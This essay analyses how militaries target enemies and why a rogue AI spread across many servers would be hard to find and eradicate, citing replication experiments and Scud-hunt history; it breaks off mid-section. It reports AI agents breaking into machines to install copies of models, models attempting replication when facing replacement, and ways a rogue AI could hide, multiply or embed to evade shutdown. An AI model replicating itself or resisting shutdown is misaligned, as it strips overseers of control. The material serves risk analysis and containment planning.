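# Fighting an AI with no fixed location: why distributed digital adversaries defeat conventional military targeting

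## How militaries find and strike a target, and what it means to have no fixed location

In military targeting, armed forces decide what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. They have long done this against things that occupy a place, such as bridges, airfields and headquarters. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users in ways they did not intend, might instead run as many copies, or running instances of the model, on computers owned by companies and private people in dozens of countries. Whether force could defeat such an enemy depends a good deal on what "no fixed location" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

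A commander facing an AI with no fixed location may have aircraft on the runway, authority to use them, and bombs that land within a few metres of whatever coordinates the crew enters, but she has no coordinates. No weapon can make up for that, because a kinetic attack (one that uses physical force, such as bombs, missiles or drones) first requires knowing where the target is.

### The targeting cycle

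US forces break a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The Air Force was already promoting this formula in 2000. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*, senior officers at the time expected full implementation to take at least another decade, because it required linking all the military's sensors into one network.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives a detailed public account of the steps. A newer edition has since replaced it, and readers need a military access card to open current doctrine online, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of March 2025, indicates. The outline seems not to have changed, since officers still learn the same six steps under the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August. The official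 name "joint targeting cycle" refers to a larger planning loop that runs from the commander's objectives to the final assessment. The six steps are the part of that loop that carries out the strike, and they are the part that becomes harder to carry out when the target has no fixed location.

An ordinary target shows how they work. Take a command bunker, a concrete room under a hill from which a general directs an army.

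Militaries find a bunker when a sensor picks up something that does not belong on an empty hillside, such as a ventilation shaft, a power line that leads to no visible building, or radio traffic. Analysts use what they know about the enemy's headquarters to choose areas to watch and point their sensors there, rather than searching the whole country. This works only if the target differs from its surroundings and analysts have a fair idea where to look. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "identifiable time" for how long a target remains recognisable as a threat before it blends back in with other objects, which could be years for a bunker.

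Fixing a target means establishing its position precisely enough, and for long enough, to strike it. This step must produce a positive identification, a location as accurate as the weapon requires, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike will last. For the bunker, one surveyed point on the hill is enough. The assumption is that the target has a position, which will still be correct when the bomb arrives.

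Tracking starts once the target's location is fixed and continues until someone has determined what the strike did. It hardly seems necessary for a bunker, which doesn't move, although a general inside may leave. The object under observation at noon has to be the same one that analysts identified at ten. If they lose it, they will probably have to fix its location again, and they may have to start over by finding it.

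In the step called "target," the military decides whether and how to strike the bunker. Staff officers check it against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement and a list of places that nobody may strike. They choose a weapon to suit the bunker's size, shape and hardness, and they estimate the harm to people and property nearby. If they expect that harm to exceed set limits, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. This process is based on the assumptions that destroying the bunker would bring the commander closer to her objective and that she can accept the damage to its surroundings.

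Then, in the engage step, an aircraft drops the bomb. This works only if the bunker is where the fix step located it and its function depends on its physical structure, so that breaking the roof stops the general from commanding.

Damage assessment comes last. Analysts first check whether the weapon hit and what physical damage it did, then whether the target has stopped functioning. They assess damage at three levels: the part (the roof), the target (the bunker) and the target system (the enemy's whole command network). A crater is easy to photograph, but radio silence only suggests that the general is out of action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that effects other than physical destruction may take days, weeks or months to appear. They also note that a crew can hit the right target at the right time and still fail to achieve the objective.

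Targeting doctrine covers more than fixed sites such as bunkers. Its list of target characteristics includes concealment, dispersion, mobility, whether another part of the system could take over the same function, and how readily the enemy could rebuild. Planners already consider distribution, so the claim that it defeats targeting has to be that these properties, in extreme form, leave the six steps with nothing to act on.

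### The part whose loss disables the whole

The bunker is worth bombing because of what depends on it. The usual name for this idea, "centre of gravity", comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. He borrowed the term from mechanics and used it for the source of strength that holds an enemy together, where a blow has the most effect. It might be the enemy's army, the capital or a powerful ally. In a popular uprising, he thought it lay in the leaders and public opinion. Students at the Joint Targeting School still analyse an opponent's centre of gravity in their first full practical exercise, before they draw up any targeting guidance.

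John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, turned the idea into something like a checklist by modelling an enemy as five concentric rings. Riggins (1995), in *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution*, lists them from the inside out as leadership, organic essentials, infrastructure, population and fielded military forces. "Organic essentials" are the inputs a state cannot run without, above all energy. Each ring has its own centres of gravity, and Warden wanted air forces to strike many of them at once, with leadership as the main focus, so that the whole system would stop working before it could adapt. He told Gautam, in *Interview with John Warden*, that he devised the rings to explain what air power does for a nation and that they later became a targeting tool.

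Although Clausewitz looked for one decisive point where he could and Warden looked for many, both assumed that an enemy's power depends on a limited number of parts, and that an attacker can identify them by studying the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff express the same belief in their doctrine, writing that "nearly every target system possesses some central control function."

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* includes the criticism that Warden's framework handicapped a generation of air strategists, who chased a "misty vision of landing a decisive blow" and neglected long campaigns against supply and movement, which have a better record. That criticism concerns wars against states, which have capitals and leaders. A decisive blow would be even harder to land against a rogue AI. If every copy runs from the same weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, then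 every copy may be able to do what any other can. Warden's innermost ring, leadership, would then contain either no copies or all of them. His scheme would still be of some use, because every copy needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, which belong to the ring of organic essentials. But attacking those resources would also affect the other people who use them.

### Networks with hubs and networks without them

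People under fire spread out. In September 2003 a US gunship killed eight fighters in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan, and intelligence afterwards indicated that fighters in the area had orders to split into teams of two to five to avoid presenting a large target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the strike as a success because it disrupted Taliban activity there, and it probably was. But the dispersal also meant that the next strike would face more targets, each less valuable.

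In *On Distributed Communications*, the engineer Paul Baran (1964) studied this problem from the defender's side. Working at the RAND Corporation on research for the US Air Force, he compared three network shapes to see how a communications network could keep working after an enemy attacked its nodes, its links or both.

In a centralised network, every station connects to one central switch, so destroying the switch cuts off all communication. A decentralised network, such as AT&T's long-distance telephone system of the time, has several hubs, each with its own cluster of stations. Losing one hub cuts off its cluster, and losing a few can stop most traffic. A distributed network has no hubs. Each station connects to several neighbours, so messages can go around a destroyed station. Baran wanted "several hundred major communications stations" to be able to talk to one another after an attack,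 as quoted in ibiblio's *Internet Pioneers*.

An AI is distributed in this sense if it runs on many machines, none of which is essential to the rest. Ten thousand copies that all take instructions from one server are still a centralised network, no matter how many countries they run in, and the server is the network's centre of gravity in Clausewitz's sense.

In 2000, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási made it clearer how much hubs matter. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, they compared two kinds of network by computer. In one, nearly all nodes have about the same number of links. In the other, which they call scale-free, most nodes have one or two links, while a few hubs have a great many and hold the network together. The share of nodes with *k* links in a scale-free network is proportional to *k*^−γ. For the internet they took γ to be about 2.48, which makes a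 node with ten times as many links roughly 300 times rarer.

"Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks" (2000) compared a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links, with one whose links were spread evenly. Each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The study deleted nodes either at random or in order, starting with the best connected, and measured damage by the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. Deleting a random 5% of nodes from the scale-free network left this average unchanged, because random deletion mostly hits nodes with few links. Deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it, and deleting about 18% in this order broke the network into small fragments. Targeting the best-connected nodes added much less damage in the evenly linked network because it had no hubs.

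A map of the actual internet at the time had 6,209 nodes, each representing a whole network, such as a provider's. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average path length between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. When nodes were removed starting with the best-connected, the map broke into disconnected pieces after losing about 3% of them, or fewer than 200 networks.

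Finding the hubs may not be enough to defeat a distributed enemy, because the simulation behind this result makes assumptions that a real attacker can't rely on. The simulated attacker knows how many links every node has, every deletion succeeds, and nobody repairs or rewires the network in the meantime. *Error and attack tolerance* has become one of the best-known papers in its field, but *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that experts know of several caveats to its result that have received far less attention than the result itself.

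For an enemy made of software, the more important limit is that Albert and colleagues measured only whether nodes could still reach one another. A node that drops out of the main cluster has lost its connections but is otherwise intact. A telephone that reaches nobody is useless, but a copy of an AI that has lost touch with the others may carry on with whatever it was doing. Removing hubs could therefore achieve containment, which means stopping a rogue AI from spreading or coordinating while its existing copies survive. It would not achieve eradication, which means removing every copy and all stored weights from which a person or a surviving copy could restart it.

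### Four things that "no fixed location" can mean

Every running copy of an AI has a location at any given moment, because it runs on some machine in some building. People who say a digital enemy has no location may mean that it is hidden, that it moves, that it exists in many places at once, or that it sits inside something the attacker can't hit without doing unacceptable damage. Each of these problems breaks the targeting cycle at a different step.

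A hidden target has one location that the attacker does not know. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a large house in plain view in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but US intelligence did not know he was there. Hiding defeats only the find step, so once analysts had followed a courier to the house, the remaining steps went much as they would for any building. A single copy of an AI on a rented server under an inconspicuous name would be hidden in the same way, and one good lead could be enough to find and destroy it.

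Mobility protects a target only if the target moves before the weapon arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe mobile ballistic missiles as "known but not located": the attacker knows that the launchers exist and what they look like, but a position goes out of date before anyone can use it. This makes the launchers hard to fix and then track, as coalition aircrews found when they hunted Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. If a launcher halts for thirty minutes and the attacker needs forty to get from detection to impact, the bomb hits an empty road, but an attacker who needs only twenty can treat the launcher as an ordinary target. Mobility alone is thus a weaker defence than it sounds, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* cautions against assuming that moving targets always call for improvised attacks, since planners can schedule strikes on most of them in advance.

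Something that exists in many places at once can survive even when the attacker knows exactly where some of it is. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had put the file on a public file-sharing network. Meta could ask particular websites to take it down, and each removal eliminated a copy. But nobody knew how many disks held the file by then, so nobody could tell when the last copy was gone. Against such a target, the early steps of the targeting cycle may all succeed repeatedly. The failure comes at the assess step, because each successful strike changes almost nothing about the target system as a whole. This also weakens the case for striking at all, since no single target contributes much to the objective.

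The remaining case is an enemy embedded in systems that the attacker needs. In the standard military example, described by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a commander wants to stop enemy flights from an airfield that her own side will need after capturing it, so cratering the runway would be a poor choice. She knows where the airfield is, can reach it and could easily confirm the damage. The process breaks down at the target step, when somebody has to accept the loss of the runway. A copy of the AI running in a commercial data centre alongside hospital records, bank payments and perhaps the attacker's own logistics software presents the same problem, and its pursuers may also be unable to tell which racks it is using.

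A rogue AI could make itself hard to strike by hiding, moving, running many copies, or embedding itself in systems that a strike would also destroy. These defenses differ in how well they would work against a commander with a live map of every copy. Hiding would be worthless, and moving would help only if copies could move faster than her weapons. The value of having many copies would depend on how many there were, how quickly she could strike them, and how quickly the survivors could make more. Embedding would be as hard to overcome as before, because striking a copy would still destroy the systems around it. Much of the discussion of AI having "no location" treats the whole problem as one of finding the copies, which seems right for perhaps half of it. A capable rogue AI would presumably try all four defenses at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

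### Five questions for any attempt

The six steps and the ways they fail suggest five questions to ask about any effort against a dispersed enemy, whether it is a bombing campaign, a police operation or a weapon nobody has built yet.

- Was the target located? The standard depends on the tool. A bomb needs coordinates. A court order may need only the name of a company and an account number, which can be much easier to get.
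- Did the blow reach it? An attacker can know where something is and still be unable to touch it, because it lies too deep underground or on a server in a country that will not cooperate.
- Did it grow back? The rate matters more than the toll. If an attacker removes a hundred copies a day and the survivors start a hundred and twenty, the enemy is larger every evening, whatever the daily count of successes.
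- Could success be confirmed? A dispersed enemy that has gone quiet may be dead, cut off or waiting, and from outside these can look alike. An attacker who cannot tell them apart does not know when to stop.
- What else was broken? This covers the damage to bystanders and also the damage to the attacker's own side, including the networks and power supplies that the next round of searching would need.

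## What an AI needs to run, and how many copies a campaign would have to destroy

How hard those questions are to answer depends on how many copies exist and what each one needs to run. Every running copy is in some building. A large model can run in far fewer buildings than the phrase "loose on the internet" suggests, but a small one can run in a great many.

### Memory, chips and power

To run a model, a computer loads the model's weights, also called parameters, into memory and uses them to calculate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly, so nearly everyone who runs a large model uses accelerators, which are chips that perform many multiplications at once and have very fast memory attached.

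Memory is usually the first limit on running a large model. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, its weights take up about 1,050 gigabytes. A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The model barely fits, leaving about 78 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits halves the requirement to about 525 gigabytes but reduces quality somewhat.

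Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists the model as a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. This reduces arithmetic but saves little memory because, as systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* points out, the unused weights generally still have to be available. The deployment notes for the model's 675-billion-parameter predecessor, in NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, are consistent with estimating memory from the total number of weights and the bits used to store each one. The predecessor runs on one server of older chips at 4 bits per weight, one server of H200s at 8 bits, and several servers at 16 bits.

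The leading closed models may be larger or smaller than this. Their developers do not publish the sizes, so the example gives only a sense of scale.

Each copy also needs power. Nvidia rates an H200 at up to 700 watts, so the eight running one copy of Mistral Large 4 would draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from company reports, estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips once cooling and other equipment are included. That brings one copy to about 11 kilowatts, or what nine average American homes use. A thousand copies would need about 11 megawatts, which a large data centre could easily supply but which would be too much for a hidden basement.

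A copy also needs bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between parts of the system. Inside a server, the chips swap intermediate results for every token over links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. A rogue AI that could not get such a server might try to spread one copy over many home computers. Suppose it used 25 gaming machines, each with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which together would be just enough for the 4-bit version. If passing results from one machine to the next took 40 milliseconds, each token would take a second and a page of text about ten minutes. Working on many pages at once could recover some of the lost output, but each page would still be slow.

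A single copy split over 25 machines would also be fragile. If each machine is switched on and connected 99% of the time, all 25 are available together only 78% of the time, and the copy stops whenever one drops out, unless it keeps spares. Splitting a copy gives an attacker more places to break it, so a rogue AI gains resilience from having many whole copies instead.

### Small models and large ones

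A rogue AI could avoid the hardware problem by running a smaller model. One with 27 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good gaming computer can hold. How much ability the AI would lose depends on the task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model of this size, Qwen3.6-27B, on breaking into a computer and installing a working copy of itself there. Qwen succeeded in 33% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then two months old, also succeeded in 33% when it tried to install another open model, and GPT-5, then nine months old, succeeded in none. On that evidence, a small open model trails some frontier models by less than a year, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%.

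A harder programming task produced larger differences between the models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked models to write a program that trains a new, tiny language model able to pass the program on. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the eighteen compressed models he ran on local hardware succeeded, though some had 30 billion parameters.

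A large model can't simply shrink itself to fit, either. Hintze also had one of the smallest pre-trained models train a successor on samples of its own output. This took billions of tokens and days of chip time, and the successor acquired only part of the original's knowledge. He concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce this way for now. A rogue frontier model could download and run an existing small model, but the copies on people's laptops would then be of a different, weaker AI.

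### Where the chips are

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in "H100-equivalents", weighting each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 2026, and it must now be far too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the group's findings up to November 2026, reports 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity in a year. At that pace, the total would pass 30 million before the end of 2026. Most of the underlying estimates could be off by half in either direction.

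Counting chips gives a better estimate of how many copies would fit than measuring speed does. Nvidia told investors that it had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and three million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, a disclosure that Epoch AI uses to check its own model. Even an eight-chip server of H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, has 640 gigabytes, enough for the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4. Seven million chips would make 875,000 such servers. No rogue AI would come near this upper limit, since it would have to take every server from its owner. But 1% of them would still host nearly 9,000 copies, and a single copy can work on many tasks at once.

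A few companies own most of these machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI examined in November has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

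Copies of a large model would have to sit in buildings whose owners are known, keep records of their customers, and can switch the machines off without any bombing, which mostly helps an attacker. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call shutting down an AI that is confined to data centres "relatively technically straightforward". If the AI has spread widely over personal computers, they think it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible at all. In both cases, someone first has to find out which hardware the AI is running on, and they warn that this could be effectively impossible.

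If the five companies hold 71%, everyone else still holds 29%, which is more than four million H100-equivalents even on the old January total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most leading AI developers run their models on somebody else's chips, so the owner of a server may have little idea what a customer is doing with it.

### The chance of destroying every copy

Suppose an attack on *n* copies destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is *pⁿ*, and on average *n*(1 − *p*) copies survive.

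| Copies | Chance of destroying all at *p* = 99% | Chance of destroying all at *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Even a 99% success rate, which would be excellent for an air force, would leave an average of ten copies running out of a thousand. To have a 90% chance of destroying all thousand, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 9,500.

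In practice, *p* is probably well below 99%, because it covers the whole chain from finding a copy to hitting it. If finding, fixing, tracking and engaging each succeed 99% of the time, *p* is only about 96%, and the chance of destroying all hundred copies falls from 37% to about 2%.

Attackers do get more than one attempt, though. If the survivors stay put and do not multiply, a second pass with the same 99% success rate raises the combined *p* to 99.99%, and the chance of destroying all thousand copies rises from almost nothing to 90%. But the copies that survive the first pass are likely to be the hard ones to find, which lowers *p* on the second, and they may make more copies between passes.

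How much that interval matters depends on how fast the copies regrow. Suppose the attacker removes a fraction *q* of the copies each day and the survivors then double. Each day's number is 2(1 − *q*) times the previous day's, so the population shrinks only if *q* is more than one half. If there are 1,000 copies at the start, removing 60% a day brings the average number below one in 31 days. If the attacker removes only 40% a day, the population grows to roughly 237,000 in a month, even though the attacker destroys 400 copies on the first day and more each day after.

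If the copies multiply more slowly, the attacker can remove a much smaller share of them each day. The share is about 9.5% if they double once a week and about 2.3% if they double once a month. The doubling time may matter more than anything else in this calculation, and nobody knows what it would be for a real rogue AI.

### Why the real odds would differ

The formula *pⁿ* assumes that each copy survives or fails independently, but copies that share a building, a power line or a cloud provider survive or fail together. If the thousand copies are split evenly among ten data centres and the attacker has a 99% chance of shutting down each site, the chance of getting all of them is 90%, compared with 0.004% if the attacker had a separate 99% chance against each copy. The average number of survivors is ten in both cases, but with shared sites the attacker usually leaves none and occasionally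 leaves a hundred or more.

Correlation can therefore help the attacker a great deal, but it helps the AI when the factor the copies share protects them. If two of the ten data centres are in a country that refuses to cooperate, all the copies there survive, and so does the AI, even if the attacker destroys every copy elsewhere.

Hintze points out that a model which copies its own weight file makes a perfect copy, and that evolution requires variation. A weakness in one copy's weights therefore exists in all of them, and the copies cannot adapt by natural selection the way bacteria adapt to an antibiotic. They might still come to behave differently, because they can work from different instructions and notes and use different software.

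The supply of servers would also limit the AI's growth. A thousand copies that doubled every day would need 512,000 servers by the ninth day, more than half of the 875,000 in the rough count above. Owners would notice long before then that someone else was using their machines. Barnett and colleagues suggest slowing the spread earlier, with strict identity checks on customers of cloud and financial services. Waiting for hardware to wear out would not slow the spread, since AI chips generally last several years.

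The 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes about two and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit a second, and nearly five days over a home line that uploads 20 megabits a second. Hintze argues that the size of current models would make their covert spread easy to detect, though he adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. His argument seems right for home connections and small companies, but it is less convincing for a large data centre, where moving a terabyte is routine.

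All these sums count only running copies, so they understate what an attacker would have to destroy to eradicate the AI. A file of weights on a disk needs no accelerator and hardly any electricity, and it gives off no signal. A terabyte fits on a portable drive. The file does nothing until a person or a running copy loads it onto suitable hardware, but an attacker who stopped every running copy and missed one disk would have contained the AI without eradicating it. If the rogue AI were built on a model whose weights anyone can download, eradication would have been out of reach from the start, as it was with LLaMA.

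### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have partly tested whether a rogue AI could reach a thousand copies. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a "rogue replication" threat model. According to Air and colleagues, it treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. At the time, it mostly described something that AI models could not yet do.

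The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since broken replication into component tasks. Its RepliBench tests cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on other computers, and remaining on those computers. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, usually succeeded at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Across its own evaluations, the institute saw success rates rise from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It cautioned that success in these controlled settings does not show that a model could replicate under real conditions.

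The caution is warranted because an AI has to get a long series of steps right, and the chance of doing so shrinks with each step. A model that completes each of four stages 60% of the time, independently, completes all four only 13% of the time. The same multiplication works against an attacker who has to destroy a thousand targets.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in over 1,000 experiments. They gave an agent a single instruction, to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there, and counted a success only if the new copy answered requests. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) to 16% (Opus 4.5, November 2025) and 81% (Opus 4.6, February 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 reached 33%. These closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open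 model, Qwen3.5-122B. When Qwen was the agent and installed a copy of itself, it succeeded 19% of the time.

The researchers also let the copies replicate. In one demonstration, an agent started on a machine in Canada spread without further human help to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, while the last copy was still working. In the laboratory, however, the larger Qwen model's success rate over successive generations was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

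Several features of the experiment make the results look stronger than they are. Each target had one deliberate, easy weakness and no defences. In the demonstration, each target also had a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few hijackable computers have. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs. Counting refusals lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%. The study measured whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would try on their own. Air and colleagues cite other work in which models did try, for example when they learned that their developers were about to replace them.

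Still, going from 6% to 81% in nine months on an unchanged test is a large improvement, and the easy targets cannot explain it because they were just as easy for the older model. Meanwhile, developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic has dropped it from the capabilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

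### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (NDTV, *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that carry out one operator's instructions. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

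He was reasoning from an incident that July, in which OpenAI agents running on the company's own machines attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The attack did little harm, but Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him arguing that a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could have done catastrophic damage. He also said that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

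Sabin (2026) found in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security specialists disagreed about this. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that the internet contains so many different networks and technologies that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that nobody had shown the steps from concept to reality.

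Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the objection most relevant to hardware. A traditional botnet costs its operator almost nothing to run because the hijacked devices do the work, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off. If it uses an open model, somebody still has to supply the chips. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet."

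The replication tests support part of Amodei's case. AI's ability to break into machines and set up new copies of itself is improving about as fast as he says, and his deadline falls between March and September 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. The tests offer much less support for the "the entire internet" part of his claim, because most devices online could not hold even a small model.

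A swarm of hijacked devices could be dangerous even if none of them ran any AI. A few hundred copies of the AI on good servers could direct millions of cameras, routers and office computers. The damage might then be worldwide even though the AI ran in only a handful of data centres. Its pursuers would have to find a few hundred servers instead of millions of devices, although the traffic from the devices might make those servers hard to identify.

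## Mobile missiles and insurgent cells in Iraq

In 1991, coalition air forces spent six weeks struggling to find about three dozen missile launchers in Iraq, a shorter target list than a few hundred servers. Fifteen years later, US special operations forces had more success there against insurgents, who were even harder to tell from their surroundings, and much of the difference came from what the forces did after each successful strike.

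### The Scud hunt

Iraq's Scuds were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly farther. They were too inaccurate to do much military damage. Saddam Hussein fired them at Israel, hoping that it would retaliate and that the Arab states would then leave the coalition. He also fired them at Saudi Arabia, where one hit a barracks on 25 February and killed 28 American soldiers.

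The coalition first bombed Iraq's fixed launch sites, whose positions it knew. Iraq never fired from these sites, which served as decoys, and it had moved much of its mobile force out of its bases by the end of August 1990. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) reports that the mobile crews hid their launchers in gullies, in culverts, under highway bridges and in roadside holding pens, and usually came out at night to fire. Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and launch, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. They also stayed off the radio and probably took their orders by landline or courier.

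A missile launch revealed the launcher's position because soldiers could see the fireball from thirty miles away across flat desert. But the launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, which left a circle of 78 square miles to search, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. When British special forces spotted a launcher themselves, they waited 50 minutes or more for an aircraft to bomb it. In targeting-cycle terms, the coalition kept finding launchers but could not fix them for long enough to strike.

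Faster aircraft would not have solved this. In trials shortly before the war, American crews flying at night over a real Scud launcher found it almost impossible to pick out, even with its exact coordinates. During the war, circling aircrews saw 42 launches but dropped bombs in only eight cases.

Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives the total effort as 2,493 sorties, which makes the hunt look more focused than it was. Commonly cited totals of about that size include support flights and roughly 1,000 patrols that found no Scuds and bombed something else. About 1,460 strikes hit targets connected with the missiles. Nearly half of those hit fixed sites or culverts and overpasses where a launcher might be hidden, and another 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. Only about 215 attacked what the crews took to be mobile launchers.

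### Eighty kills and no proof

Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers and special forces claimed about ten more, although US intelligence had estimated at the start of the war that Iraq owned 36.

The Pentagon's own postwar study, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, accepted that a few launchers may have been destroyed but found "no indisputable proof" that aircraft had hit even one, as Rosenau quotes it. UN inspectors later counted 19 surviving launchers, though some may have been in pieces. Subtracting 19 from 36 doesn't reliably show how many the coalition destroyed, because 36 was an estimate. A senior intelligence official admitted that nobody had an accurate count of the launchers or knew where they were.

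Decoys explain some of the false kills. Some of Iraq's were made in East Germany, and UN observers on the ground could not tell the best ones from real launchers at more than 25 yards. Many of the other false kills were ordinary vehicles. On 30 January the US command showed reporters a video of an F-15E destroying what a spokesman said were at least three launchers but were probably commercial fuel trucks. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) reached a similar conclusion about many of the other claims after reviewing satellite and gun-camera images. It added that Iraqi crews could quickly move or hide a damaged launcher, so a real hit might also have gone unrecorded.

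These errors lasted well into the campaign because commanders were hearing of dozens of kills while launches were declining.

### Whether the hunt reduced launches

According to a declassified Air Force text released by the Department of Defense (1996), the hunt forced Iraq to cut its missile launches from five a day in the first ten days to one a day for the rest of the war. Rosenau gives 33 launches in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. Launches were lowest in the third and fourth weeks and then rose again, so the crews seem to have adapted.

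Iraq's weekly rate of Scud launches was about 35% lower in 1991 than in the 1988 "war of the cities" against Iran, when no air force was seriously hunting the launchers. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the 1991 hunt had probably contributed to the drop, but it did not call the numbers conclusive because Iraq had different aims in the two wars.

Special forces hunted for missiles in western Iraq, where Iraq launched them at Israel, but not in the south, where it launched them at Saudi Arabia, so comparing the two regions is another test of whether the hunt reduced launches. Rosenau reports that after the first week Iraq fired at both countries at about the same rate, which suggests that the teams on the ground made little difference. The Defense Intelligence Agency saw the western share of launches shrinking throughout the war and found this "especially telling". The two accounts are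 hard to reconcile, and 55 launches are too few to show whether the teams made a difference.

The hunt probably made crews cautious and prevented some launches, but destroyed few launchers or none. General Peter de la Billière, the senior British commander, defended it on roughly those grounds after the war. The hunt also helped persuade Israel to stay out of the fighting, which was what Washington needed most. But Iraq still had 62 complete missiles and the launchers to fire them when the war ended. The coalition had achieved something like containment, and only while its aircraft stayed overhead.

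### Raids that found the next target

Al-Qaeda in Iraq, led by the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, presented a similar problem on a larger scale. Its fighters lived among civilians, and it ran separate networks for money, bomb-making, weapons and propaganda. Task Force 714, a US special operations force under General Stanley McChrystal, carried out 18 raids against the group in August 2004. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018) quotes McChrystal's later remark that, great as those raids were, they "couldn't make a dent" in the insurgency. In 2006, the task force carried out 300 raids in one month.

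The method behind the increase is known as F3EAD, for find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate. Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), in *Employing ISR*, explain a version without the last step, drawing on the work of special operations task forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. (Flynn had been McChrystal's intelligence chief.)

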